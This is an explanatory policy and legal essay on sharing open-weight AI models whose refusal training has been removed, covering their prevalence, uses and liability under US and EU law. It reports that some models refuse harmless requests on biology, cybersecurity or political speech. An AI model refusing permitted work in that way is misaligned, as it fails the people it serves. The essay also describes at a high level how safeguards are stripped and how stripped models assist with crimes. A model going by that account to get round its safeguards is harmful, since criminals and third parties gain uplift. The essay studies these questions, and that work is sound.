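# Responsibility and disclosure rules for sharing open-weight AI models with their safeguards removed

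## What safety-stripped models are and who shares them

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer has published its weights, the billions of numbers, set during training, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone can download the weights, run the model on their own hardware and change it. Developers of the major open-weight language models usually train them to refuse some requests, such as requests for help building a bomb or writing malware. A safety-stripped model is an open-weight model in which someone has deliberately undone that training. Their makers tend to call these models "uncensored" or "abliterated" (a blend of "ablation" and "obliteration"), and publish thousands of them on the same websites as the originals.

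When someone commits a crime with a safety-stripped model, several people have helped put it on the criminal's computer, and governments have not settled which of them should be held responsible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of the science that over 100 experts helped produce, includes among the open problems for policymakers the question of who is accountable when people modify open-weight models for harmful purposes.

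### Open weights and trained refusals

A closed model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT or Gemini, stays on servers that its developer controls, and users send it requests over the internet. Hadley (2026), who founded Tech Against Terrorism and directs a benchmark programme on terrorist misuse of AI, writes in *Guardrails Under Test* that the developer can update, restrict or withdraw the model and see who is using it for what. The developer of an open-weight model gives up these abilities for every copy that someone downloads. A downloaded model runs without an internet connection and sends no record of its use to anyone.

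Refusals come from a late stage of training. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers and mark the better one, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and further training pushes the main model towards answers the second model scores highly. If the raters consistently prefer a refusal to a recipe for a nerve agent, the weights shift until the model refuses. Because this behaviour is stored in the weights, anyone who downloads them gets it too.

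Developers of closed models add further protection outside the weights. They run separate filters that check requests and replies, and they monitor accounts for signs of abuse. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes this layering of safeguards across training, deployment and later monitoring as a way to limit the damage when any one of them fails. Someone who runs an open-weight model at home can leave out the filters and monitoring. The only remaining safeguard is then the model's trained refusals, which a modifier removes.

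Stripping a model changes its weights, so the model and every copy made from it answer plainly worded requests that the original would refuse. "Jailbreaking" leaves the weights unchanged and relies on wording a request so cleverly that the model answers when it should refuse. A company that discovers a jailbreak can often block it. Removing the safeguards is cheap and increasingly automated, and a team led by the University of Waterloo and the non-profit FAR.AI could tamper with all 21 of the leading open-weight models it tested, according to the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*.

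*Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on policy for advanced open-weight models, says that such models come with "no undo button". After a release, the developer can delete its own download page or publish a more robust version, but it cannot reach the copies that other people already hold, and those people do not need the new version. The copies also cross borders freely, so *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the misuse of open-weight models as a problem in which all countries share an interest. The 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report* estimates that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by less than a year, so the stakes rise with each release.

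### The people in the chain

Changing and republishing other people's models is ordinary practice, and most of it has nothing to do with safeguards. A hospital might train a general model further on medical text; a hobbyist might compress one to fit on a laptop. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of downloads from Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing models, found that 21% of them went to models that someone had trained further on selected examples. Another 7% or so of all downloads went to models at least two rounds of changes away from the original. Safety-stripped models pass through the same hands:

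- The original developer trains the model and first publishes its weights. Meta, Alibaba, Google, Mistral and DeepSeek have all done this.
- The modifier changes the weights, here by removing the safeguards.
- The re-sharer takes a model that someone else has modified and publishes it again, usually in a compressed format that runs on home computers.
- The host operates the platform on which all of them upload their files.
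- The user runs the model and decides what to ask it.

One person can fill two of these roles, but 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) found that only 24% of the accounts that strip models also repackage them. A rule that named only modifiers would therefore miss most re-sharers.

Some firms both modify a model and operate it, selling access to a stripped version that they run on their own servers. Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* describes a Palo Alto start-up that removed the refusals from a Chinese laboratory's open-weight model and began selling the result around the end of August 2026. The launch drew wide coverage in September, but the start-up had sold earlier models, and 10a Labs documents another service that offers several stripped models at tiered prices. Because such firms keep the weights, they have the same control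 as the developer of a closed model and can refuse a customer or a topic. A spokesperson for the Palo Alto start-up told Gizmodo that its models will not produce text describing child sexual abuse or self-harm.

### How many there are, and how they behave

*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) counts the stripped language models on Hugging Face and tests whether they do what their makers advertise. Sokhansanj searched the platform for models whose names, tags or descriptions contained words such as "uncensored", "abliterated" or "unfiltered". By 9 September 2025 the search had found 8,608 repositories (pages that each normally hold one model's files) under 1,303 accounts. These made up less than 0.5 per cent of the more than two million models on Hugging Face at the time. Users had downloaded them at least 43 million times, roughly as often as they had downloaded a single popular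 unmodified model.

The top five accounts received 60.6% of the downloads, and the top twenty received 85.8%. Many of the busiest accounts appeared to belong to individuals or small teams, some of whom nobody has been able to identify.

The total of 8,608 could be too high because the search terms included "roleplay" and "unlock", which people also attach to models with their safeguards intact, and because a compressed copy counted the same as a newly stripped model. It could also be too low, since the search would have missed a stripped model with an innocuous name and an empty description. The download figures count file transfers, and one person may download the same file many times.

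Sokhansanj chose 20 modified models from the main model families, all small enough to run on high-end consumer hardware, and five unmodified ones for comparison, and gave all 25 the same 50 prompts. An AI model drafted the prompts and Sokhansanj edited them. The prompts were requests for criminal instructions, prejudiced or false claims, and content that EU or Chinese rules forbid. GPT-5, an OpenAI model, then graded the replies, counting a reply as compliance if it gave the user at least part of the requested content. To check the grading, Sokhansanj also marked 300 of the replies, and GPT-5's grades matched on whether the model had complied in 99.7% of cases.

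On average, the unmodified models complied with 19.2% of the prompts and the modified ones with 80.0%. The gap was widest for harmful instructions, a category that includes phishing scripts and drug synthesis, where compliance rose from almost nothing to more than 75%. Model size made no consistent difference, and one modified model with about 14 billion parameters complied more often than many larger ones. The September 2025 preprint gave the modified models' average as 74.1%, and that older figure still circulates. The journal also published a two-page notice on the article in January 2026, which is worth checking for anyone who relies on the exact numbers.

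Two features of the study's design limit what the 80% figure shows. The five unmodified models were not the parents of all twenty modified ones, so the study compares two groups rather than the same models before and after modification. The "unsafe" prompts are also varied. One asks for step-by-step instructions for making methamphetamine, while another asks for a poem in praise of Tibetan independence or Taiwan's sovereignty, which Chinese rules forbid but most readers elsewhere would consider acceptable. The average therefore overstates the change in dangerous behaviour as those readers would define it, though the jump on harmful instructions does not depend on such cases.

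It is less clear whether stripping also makes a model worse at ordinary work. In Sokhansanj's test, about 3% of the modified models' replies were errors or nonsense, while the unmodified models made no errors. Sokhansanj concluded that users give up little capability. Hadley is more cautious, writing in *CTC Sentinel* that stripped models can perform measurably worse and that the outcome is uncertain for the largest models. The two accounts are compatible, because counting garbled replies would not detect worse reasoning in a model that still writes fluently.

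NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (May 2026), carried by WYSU, reported that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 "abliterated" models, up from about 600 in 2024. This count covers only one method of removing safeguards, so the fact that it is lower than Sokhansanj's broader count is not evidence of a decline. It also counts listings rather than users, and outsiders cannot know whether the number of users has risen tenfold too.

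### What people use them for

Defenders of these models most often cite security work. A company testing whether its staff will fall for a fraudulent email, or whether its network will withstand an intruder, needs realistic attacks, and a model with its refusals intact may decline to write them. The Palo Alto start-up markets its product for this purpose. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that models without guardrails can help with cybersecurity research and with catching bad actors. Samuel Hunter, of a counterterrorism research centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, said that law enforcement may use them to simulate possible terrorist attacks. Both men have also warned about the dangers.

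Researchers tamper with safeguards to find out how well they resist it, as the team at Waterloo did. Fiction writers run into refusals when a plot calls for violence or sex. Storytelling and role-play tools, many of them erotic, make up a small part of the software that 10a Labs found running on stripped models.

Some people want a model without safeguards simply because refusal training also blocks harmless requests. Gizmodo reports that many customers complained after Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, because it refused harmless questions that touched on biology or cybersecurity. Some needless refusals have a political slant. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, published *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026), which tested commercial models with requests for material such as flyers and poems criticising governments. The models refused 14% of requests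 about permissive governments and 34% of those about restrictive ones. A dissident who is refused a leaflet has a fair complaint, but it is a weaker argument for removing every refusal, since a developer could instead train the model to refuse less often and more accurately.

The harmful uses of stripped models are easy to list, but it is hard to count how often they occur. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of stripped models in cybercrime, names malware, scams and child sexual abuse material among the things they can produce. NPR reported on a member of a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to work out what explosives would bring down a skyscraper. It also reported on a user of a cybercrime forum who asked how to get an AI model to make scam calls and was pointed to a tool for stripping safeguards. Hunter worried less about the information stripped models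 provide than about the encouragement. He said that in demonstrations, some responded to a plan to build a bomb with cheerful enthusiasm, and he feared the effect on someone with no other company.

These are anecdotes, and the first is an unverified boast. *Beyond the Binary* acknowledges that the world has not yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but warns against treating this as evidence of safety. Nobody has measured what share of use is harmful, because the models run on private machines. The defenders' case has the same gap, since nobody has counted the security teams and novelists either. Nor can anyone tell from the model itself which sort of user it will have. Bengio and colleagues note that features that help in medicine or research can also serve harmful ends, and that it can be difficult to tell the two uses apart once the weights are public.

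### The case of A, B and C

A hypothetical case makes the possible rules easier to compare. A developer trains a model with 32 billion parameters (another word for weights) to refuse requests for help with crime. The developer then publishes it under a permissive licence, which lets anyone use, change and republish the model on a few easy conditions. Person A downloads the model, removes the refusals and uploads the result to a hosting platform. Person B, who has never been in touch with A, repackages A's version in a compressed format and uploads that to the same platform under B's own account. Person C, a stranger to both, downloads B's copy and commits a crime with help that the original model would have refused to give.

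B never touched the safeguards, but B's contribution may have mattered a lot to C. At the usual two bytes per parameter, A's version takes up about 64 gigabytes, and a good consumer graphics card has only 16 to 24 gigabytes of memory, so C might never have got it to work. Compressed to half a byte per parameter, the model takes up about 16 gigabytes, and C can run it on a well-equipped home computer.

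Suppose A reconsiders and deletes the upload a week later. B's copy stays online. If the platform then removes B's copy too, C still has the file, and so does everyone else who downloaded it.

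## The case for punishing harmful use and leaving sharing free

One answer to the case of A, B and C is for the law to punish C and leave the other two alone. C committed a crime, and it is the same crime whether C learned the method from a chatbot, a library book or a friend. A and B published files that have lawful uses, and neither had heard of C. People who take this view want no special rule on removing a model's safeguards or on sharing the result.

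This view is part of a wider objection to regulating AI by what someone could do with it. Stoica (2026), in *We don’t imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime*, asked why anyone would regulate AI that way. a16z, a venture capital firm with money in AI companies, compares AI to hammers, arguing that the law punishes a person who attacks someone with a hammer and that lawmakers have not written a separate code for making hammers. FIRE, a US free-speech group, has urged legislators to look to existing law, such as fraud and defamation law, before they make developers broadly liable for whatever a model might produce. The hammer comparison assumes that a model with its safeguards removed is about as dangerous as a hammer. Governments regulate who may make and sell explosives, so the comparison can't settle the matter without evidence of how dangerous these models are.

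### Control over the harmful act

Dries Buytaert, who founded the web-publishing software Drupal, argues in *Responsibility follows control* (2026) that each party should answer for its own decisions. Open weights divide the control that the developer of a closed model keeps. The original developer decides how to train the model and whether to release it, the host decides what to display about a file's origin, a firm that builds a product decides what data and tools the model can reach, and the user decides whether to misuse it. Buytaert points out that someone could run a fraudulent website on Drupal, and the Drupal project would not be responsible merely because the fraudster used its code.

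In the hypothetical case, C typed the requests, read the replies and acted on them. A and B could not see or stop any of this, because the model ran on C's own computer.

The comparison with Drupal does not fit A, however. Drupal's programmers did not take a fraud check out of somebody else's software, whereas A knew that the model had a protection and chose to remove it and publish the result. If people are responsible for what they control, A is responsible for those choices, even if not for C's crime.

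Buytaert would also hold some people upstream of the user responsible. Distributors would have to show where a file came from and that it is intact, a duty that could apply to B as well as the host. He also cites the state laws that can make a bar liable for serving a visibly drunk customer who later hurts someone. Unlike a bartender, who can see the customer, A never sees C, so the bar rule better fits a modifier who hands over a model after hearing what the customer plans to do with it.

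The control argument is therefore a good reason not to treat A as C's accomplice. It does not excuse A from duties that concern the removal itself, such as telling people about it.

Punishing C also requires finding C, who may live abroad and whose use of the model left no record on anyone else's servers. For the worst crimes, punishment comes too late even if C is found. Buytaert therefore accepts an exception that lets a government block a model's release if the release would make mass-casualty or similar harm much easier and blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. As of July 2026, he had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model had reached that threshold, though he thought one eventually would.

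### The owner's say over the machine

*Uncensored Models* (2023) is an early defence of models with their safeguards removed, written by Hartford, who makes them. He first argues from ownership that a model should obey its user as a toaster does: "It's my computer, it should do what I want." He adds that refusals reflect one country's culture and one company's politics, that they hinder novelists, and that anyone who wants to train different values into a model needs one without the old values. He ends by telling readers that they are responsible for what they do with the output, as they would be with a knife, a car or a lighter.

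The property argument is strongest when someone removes a model's safeguards and keeps the model private. Nobody else gains anything from the change, and to enforce a ban the state would have to inspect what people run at home. The argument is much weaker once that person uploads the model, because rights over one's own computer do not settle what one may give to strangers. Similarly, being allowed to take the brakes off a car kept in a garage does not imply being allowed to sell it in that condition.

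To defend the upload, Hartford must also claim that other people are entitled to a model that obeys them, and that most of them cannot remove the safeguards themselves. This is plausible for the novelist, but C can use the same upload. Hartford agrees that public chatbots should refuse dangerous questions, but he thinks whoever runs a model should decide what it refuses.

### What a stripped model adds

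If C could have found the same help with a search engine, A's upload made little difference. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) turned this thought into a test of "marginal risk", the risk that an open model adds to what already exists. The test has six steps, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises. Suppose that C's crime was a fraud by email:

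1. Specify the threat: a lone fraudster who wants convincing messages in bulk.
2. Estimate the risk without open models, since fraudsters wrote such messages before AI.
3. List the existing defences, such as spam filters and bank checks.
4. Present evidence of how much the published weights add.
5. Judge how hard it would be to defend against that addition.
6. State the assumptions and what remains uncertain.

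Kapoor and colleagues looked at earlier studies of the risks of open models and found that many lacked sufficient evidence. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with cheap and accessible alternatives, even though a model that only replicates the capabilities of those alternatives adds minimal risk.

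Two experiments published in February 2026 did compare AI with the internet alone, with differing results. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang and colleagues, 2026), novices worked at a computer on eight sets of biosecurity-related problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those who could use language models were about four times as accurate as those who had only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 6.9). On three of the four sets with expert results, the novices with AI also outscored experts who had only the internet.

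*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes the other experiment, a randomised laboratory trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt tasks that together model the steps of making a virus. Half could use only the internet, and the rest could also use leading closed models with their safety filters switched off. The core tasks were completed by 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet group, or roughly four people and five. With so few finishers, the trial could easily have missed a real difference. Active Site, which ran the trial, reports that the AI group did better on 16 of 17 smaller measures.

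The most likely explanation is that a model supplies knowledge more readily than laboratory skill. If so, the search-engine argument is stronger for crimes that need hands-on skill than for fraud or malware, where the product is text. It is weakest for sexual imagery. Kapoor and colleagues, who are sympathetic to open models, name fake intimate images of real people as a new risk and warn that AI-generated child abuse material may overwhelm the police.

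Neither trial isolates the effect of what A did. That would take an experiment that gave one group the original model and another the stripped version, and let both use search engines. These capabilities are also spreading. If open models trail closed ones by less than a year, anyone can now download a model about as good as those in the laboratory trial.

A could also say that thousands of stripped models were already online, so one more changed nothing. But every uploader can say the same, and together their uploads created that supply. The January 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* describes a similar problem across generations of models. If regulators compare each release only with the one before, many small increases can add up to an unacceptable risk that nobody approved. To avoid this, the report describes setting a tolerable level of risk first and measuring every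 addition against it.

### The cost to harmless modifiers

Most modifications have nothing to do with safeguards, so a rule that imposed testing, paperwork or liability on everyone who changes a model would also burden hospitals and hobbyists. A volunteer who needed a lawyer before uploading a compressed model would probably stop uploading. Buytaert warns that rules only the largest laboratories can satisfy may protect those laboratories from competition without making anyone safer.

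Open-source advocates pressed this point through 2026, after reports that US officials might restrict Chinese open-weight models. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an industry letter from July, called for wider access and more competition. Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) accuses the company, in the rest of its title, of wanting to ban everything that makes such models good. In December, the Journal of Democracy's *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (2026) made the case on behalf of activists under authoritarian governments. These pieces defend publishing weights, but defending the publication of a version without refusals requires a further argument. The activists' case comes closest, given the political refusals that the Oversight Board found.

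A legislature could spare most modifiers by covering only people who deliberately remove safeguards. The hospital would then be unaffected unless its medical training weakened the model's refusals, which can happen by accident. The rule would therefore have to depend on intent, and some careful people would still worry about proving theirs. That burden is real, but much smaller than the burden of a rule on all modification. For now, it is also mostly hypothetical in the US states, where a review of AI bills by the International Center for Law & Economics found that most do not regulate how AI systems are built.

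### Whether weights are speech

In the United States, the First Amendment offers another argument for this view. It limits the government's power to restrict speech, so if weights are speech, a ban on publishing them needs a strong justification. EFF, a digital-rights group, argued in June 2026 that "code is still speech" when it objected to export controls on Anthropic's newest models. It conceded that the cybersecurity risks of advanced AI may ultimately justify limited regulation.

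The slogan "code is speech" goes back to three appeals-court cases. Export rules required Daniel Bernstein to get a licence before publishing an encryption program. In 1999 the Ninth Circuit ruled for him because cryptographers use source code, the form of a program that people write and read, to express ideas to one another. A year later, in *Junger v. Daley*, the Sixth Circuit treated all source code as protected. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit accepted that a program for unlocking copy-protected DVDs was speech, but it upheld an order against posting it because the law targeted what the code did.

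These cases protect less than the slogan suggests. The Ninth Circuit withdrew its opinion for a rehearing that never took place, and the Sixth Circuit sent the *Junger* case back without deciding whether the export rules were valid. The defendant in *Corley*, the case closest to A's situation, had also published a way around a protection that others had built into a product, and lost.

In February 2026 the Third Circuit set a more demanding test. New Jersey had made it a crime to distribute files for 3D-printing guns to residents who are not licensed or registered manufacturers, and Defense Distributed, a company that publishes such files, sued. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), the court held that the First Amendment can cover code, but not purely functional code with no expressive purpose or use. Anyone claiming protection must show that the particular use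 of the code communicates ideas. The company's complaint did not include facts showing this, so the court did not decide whether gun files are speech. In August Defense Distributed (2026) asked the Supreme Court to decide whether code that communicates ideas needs any such extra showing to be protected.

None of these cases involved model weights, and legal scholars disagree about whether the First Amendment protects sharing them. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that weights are instructions to a machine, because even a skilled engineer cannot read billions of numbers and people publish them for computers to run. Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, answers that nearly all digital speech is unreadable until a machine decodes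 it. Paradis also argues that a language model encodes human writing selected by its makers, and that the law protects this kind of editorial choice.

Paradis's reasoning might also protect some people who modify models. Someone who removes a Chinese model's refusals to discuss Tibet deliberately changes the viewpoint it presents. Removing a refusal to explain how to make methamphetamine less clearly expresses an idea.

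If courts sided with Paradis, a ban on publishing stripped models would face strict scrutiny. The government would have to show that the ban was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws meet that standard. If courts followed *Corley*, they would apply intermediate scrutiny, which requires an important interest unrelated to suppressing expression and a restriction no greater than necessary to serve it. If they found the weights purely functional, the First Amendment would not apply to the ban.

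Peter Salib, Doni Bloomfield and Rozenshtein argued in Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* (2024) that a California bill restricting the release of hazardous models would survive intermediate scrutiny. That bill dealt with the most powerful models and mass-casualty harms. A ban on every model with its safeguards removed, including the small ones people use for fiction, would be much harder to justify as no broader than necessary.

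In Europe, Open Future's *Code is speech, and speech is free* bases a similar argument on Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights. That article gives people who modify models weaker protection because it expressly allows restrictions necessary to prevent crime.

### Whether the state can require a label

The First Amendment also limits the government's power to make people speak, so a law requiring A to label the model would face its own challenge. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes three standards a court might apply. The most lenient, named after the *Zauderer* case, lets the government require a purely factual and uncontroversial statement if the requirement is reasonably related to a substantial government interest and not unduly burdensome. Under the stricter *Central Hudson* standard, the requirement must directly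 advance such an interest and go no further than necessary. Both apply only to commercial speech. The third, strict scrutiny, usually applies to other compelled statements.

A firm that sells access to a stripped model is engaged in commerce, but a hobbyist who gives one away may not be, so requiring the same label could be constitutional for the firm and not for the hobbyist. Even the firm could not count on the lenient standard. In March 2026 a federal judge declined to block a California law that makes AI developers publish summaries of their training data, but he applied the stricter *Central Hudson* test and warned that the challenger, Elon Musk's xAI, might still win. The case was on appeal in June.

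Much would depend on the wording. A statement that someone has removed a named model's refusal training is factual, and users can check it. If the law made A call the model "unsafe", A would have to endorse the government's judgment, and Sokhansanj and Arnold expect such requirements to be the hardest to defend. A duty to name the modifier faces another objection because US law also protects anonymous speech, as Coleman (2026) reminded Kentucky legislators in a presentation on AI bills. A label could avoid much of that objection by identifying the original model and the change while letting A use a pseudonym, but a victim who wanted to sue would then find it harder to identify A.

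## The case for holding modifiers and re-sharers liable for harm

Suppose A knowingly removes a model's safeguards, B re-shares the modified model, and C uses it to help plan a bombing that injures a passer-by. A court can imprison C, but C probably cannot pay the passer-by's medical bills. People who favour civil liability would let the passer-by claim the money from A, and perhaps from B.

The claim would be in tort, the part of private law that makes people compensate those they wrongfully injure. In negligence, the most common tort, it is enough that the person who modified or re-shared the model failed to take reasonable care and that someone got hurt as a result. That person need not have wanted anyone to commit a crime with the model or known that the criminal existed. They can therefore owe compensation without being the criminal's accomplice, and the criminal remains liable too.

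Holding modifiers and re-sharers liable does not require new legislation. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), a study of US law, finds that negligence already covers every activity that poses a foreseeable risk of injury, and that it is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers. The threat of a claim also gives modifiers a reason to consider harm to third parties before uploading a model. They could keep the model private, share it only with known researchers, or leave the refusals for the most dangerous requests in place.

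### Whether a gift can be negligent

Choi (2025), in *Tainted Source Code*, compares donated software with donated food and blood to answer the objection that people who give a model away should not have to pay for what others do with it. Under the common law, which judges develop case by case, a donor's charitable motive makes no difference to liability for tainted food. Legislatures later gave donors limited protection. A 1996 US statute, for example, shields people who give food in good faith, unless they were grossly negligent or did harm on purpose.

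*Open Source AI, Open Liability AI* (Choi, 2026) applies the same reasoning to models. Choi argues that the belief that open release brings immunity rests on the old doctrine that charities could not be sued, which has since fallen out of favor. Good intentions and large public benefits do not remove the duty to take care. *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt* (Atkinson, 2025) likewise argues that openness should stay within existing legal limits.

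Choi's argument rules out a defence, but it does not show that A did anything wrong. The comparison with food is also imperfect, because tainted food poisons people who use it as the donor intended, while the stripped model hurts the passer-by only because C misuses it. On the other hand, food usually spoils by accident, whereas A removed the refusals deliberately.

Open-source licences usually disclaim all liability, which may help A against a user who accepted the licence. The passer-by never accepted it.

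### Negligence, applied to A

To win in a US court, the passer-by would have to show that A owed a duty of care, that A breached it, that the breach caused the injury, and that negligence law compensates that kind of loss.

A judge decides whether A owed a duty, and can dismiss the case if A did not. Under the Restatement, an influential summary of US tort law, anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily owes a duty of reasonable care. Ramakrishnan explains that courts make exceptions for some everyday activities. For example, car dealers do not have to check that their customers have driving licences, even though some will foreseeably drive badly.

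A would ask for a similar exception. The passer-by would cite *United States v. Stevens* (2008), in which the Florida Supreme Court recognised that a holder of anthrax had a duty to guard against its theft and criminal misuse. A small model that has had its safeguards removed and is used for violent fiction is more like the car, while a model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen would be more like the anthrax. A would also have given that model to strangers rather than losing it to a thief.

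If there was a duty, the jury would ask what a reasonably careful person would have done in A's place. A's words could matter a great deal, since a page that advertises "no refusals" shows that A knew how the model would respond. In defense, A could point out that security testers and novelists use such models, and could offer evidence that this one gave little help beyond what a search engine provides. An act that would be reasonable with a weak model might therefore be negligent with a strong one.

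The most obvious precaution was not to upload the model. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, argues that courts applying negligence law examine only how carefully people carry out an activity, so they cannot find the choice to engage in it negligent. Weil would make AI developers strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of fault. Ramakrishnan replies that courts already treat some releases as negligent in themselves. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it markets a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use.

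Ramakrishnan also objects that general strict liability would cover too many cases. If a model taught a novice to program so well that the novice could break into other people's accounts, its developer would have to pay for the thefts. Such a rule for people who modify models would make the hospital and the hobbyist liable in the same way. The case against A is stronger because it rests on fault, since A removed a protection whose purpose was obvious.

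Causation would be the hardest element to prove. The passer-by must show that the injury would probably not have happened without A's negligence. C ran the model at home and left no log with anyone else. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) counts this difficulty among the basic obstacles to managing the risks of open-weight models. If the police seize C's computer, the file and any saved conversations may show which model C used. A could still argue that C would otherwise have downloaded one of the thousands of other stripped models.

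Courts have sometimes relaxed rules of proof that would defeat a whole class of deserving claims, and Ramakrishnan expects them to do so for AI. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court reasoned that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident then happens, a jury may infer that the negligence caused it. That inference would help the passer-by most where A's negligence was clear.

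Another precedent, *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), concerned a drug that many companies had made. Women injured by the drug could not tell which company had made the pills their mothers took, so the California Supreme Court let them claim damages from the makers in proportion to market share. A court could in theory divide liability among uploaders by their share of downloads. But the pills were essentially identical, while models stripped of safeguards differ widely in what they can do, and many uploaders are anonymous.

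A would also argue that C's crime broke the causal chain between the upload and the injury. But under the Restatement, a third person's crime does not release a defendant if the likelihood of that crime made the defendant's conduct negligent. The main danger in removing a model's refusals is that somebody will ask it for help with a crime, as C did. A could be liable without having foreseen C in particular. In many states, though, the jury would divide the damages according to fault and might assign most of them to C.

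Physical injuries like the passer-by's satisfy the last element, damage. But US law imposes a duty to avoid causing purely financial loss or emotional distress only in narrow circumstances. If C had used the model for email fraud instead, the victims would have lost only money and might have no claim. Negligence is therefore least useful against fraud and fake intimate images, two of the harms that stripped models may increase most.

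Ramakrishnan wants courts to widen the duty to cover cases where a model does something that would be a crime or an intentional tort if a person did it. Ramakrishnan's examples include an AI sales agent that defrauds a customer. A model that writes a fraudster's messages might also fit, since a person who knowingly wrote them could be an accomplice, but courts would have to accept both the wider duty and the comparison to a human accomplice.

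### Whether free weights are a product

The passer-by could avoid some of these difficulties by suing under product liability, the rules for people who sell or distribute defective goods. Some of these rules do not require proof of negligence. But product liability applies only to products, and US courts disagree about whether software is one. In 2025 a federal trial court in Florida held in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* that a chatbot was a product, and a Missouri appeals court held the same of a ride-hailing app. A California state judge had ruled in 2023 that social media platforms were not products.

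A hobbyist would probably escape liability in any case, because the rules cover people who distribute products commercially. Ramakrishnan considers releasing weights without a business motive "almost certainly not" a commercial distribution. The case is less clear for a company that gives a model away to attract customers to its other services, or for a modifier who takes paid commissions through the model's page. The Palo Alto start-up that sells access to a model with its safeguards removed is clearly operating commercially.

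The passer-by would also need to show that the model was defective. A stripped model does what A designed it to do, and a knife is not defective because it is sharp. Some courts look at what consumers expect, and a consumer who chose a model described as "uncensored" expects it to answer. Others weigh the product's risks against its usefulness and ask whether a safer design was feasible. This second test helps the passer-by more, because the original model shows that a version with refusals is feasible. A would answer that the security testers need a version without refusals.

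### The EU's new directive

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024/2853) replaces rules from 1985 whose application to software was uncertain. It makes manufacturers liable for defective products regardless of fault and expressly includes software. According to the European Parliament's summary of the law, *Liability for defective products*, the directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, so a stripped model already on sale before then stays under the old rules.

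Recital 13 of the directive (part of its explanatory introduction, as published by Lexaris) states that software is a product whether it sits on a device or reaches the user through the cloud, but that information and "mere source code" are not. One might argue that a bare file of weights is closer to information than to a working program. Hacker and Holweg (2025), in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, read the directive as covering AI models as well as finished systems. That seems the better reading, since people download weights to run them, but no court has settled the question.

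Under Article 8(2), anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then makes it available on the market counts as a manufacturer. Hacker and Holweg argue that changing a model's parameters to disable its refusals is typically a substantial modification, because it raises the model's risks even when it takes little computing power. They would align this test with the one that decides who is a provider under the EU AI Act.

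The EU's general product safety rules, to which the directive refers, could help A because they treat a change as substantial only if the original risk assessment did not foresee it. Developers of open-weight models now have good reason to foresee that people will remove the safeguards. Hacker and Holweg think the AI Act's definition should apply instead, but that definition also refers to changes that the original assessment did not cover, so A could still make the same argument.

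The EU Product Liability Directive will not affect most people who remove safeguards from models, because Article 2(2) excludes free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. IAPP's *EU Product Liability Directive 101* (2024) also notes this exclusion. Under Recital 14, putting such software on an open repository does not count as placing it on the market unless someone does so commercially. Supplying it in exchange for personal data can count as commercial.

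The directive covers only products supplied in the course of a commercial activity, so it applies to a start-up that sells a stripped model but not to a hobbyist who gives one away. The hobbyist is outside the directive even if the model does not qualify as open-source software, as may be the case when the original licence forbids certain uses. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) is therefore too broad when it assigns product liability to "deployers of modified models" in general.

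Only some victims can claim compensation, even from a firm. Article 6 covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property (unless it is used only for work), and the loss or corruption of data not used professionally. The passer-by would qualify, but not someone who lost savings to a fraudster or whose reputation suffered from fabricated claims.

The firm could not avoid liability by blaming C, because under Article 13(1) a third party's act does not reduce a manufacturer's liability when a defect also contributed to the damage. The passer-by would still have to prove the defect. The directive's standard is the safety the public at large is entitled to expect, so C's wish for a model without refusals would not be decisive.

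Article 10 lets a court presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. Hacker and Holweg call this a far-reaching reversal of the burden of proof. It would help a claimant who cannot explain how a model works, but it would help the passer-by less, whose main problem is that the only record of what C asked may be on C's computer.

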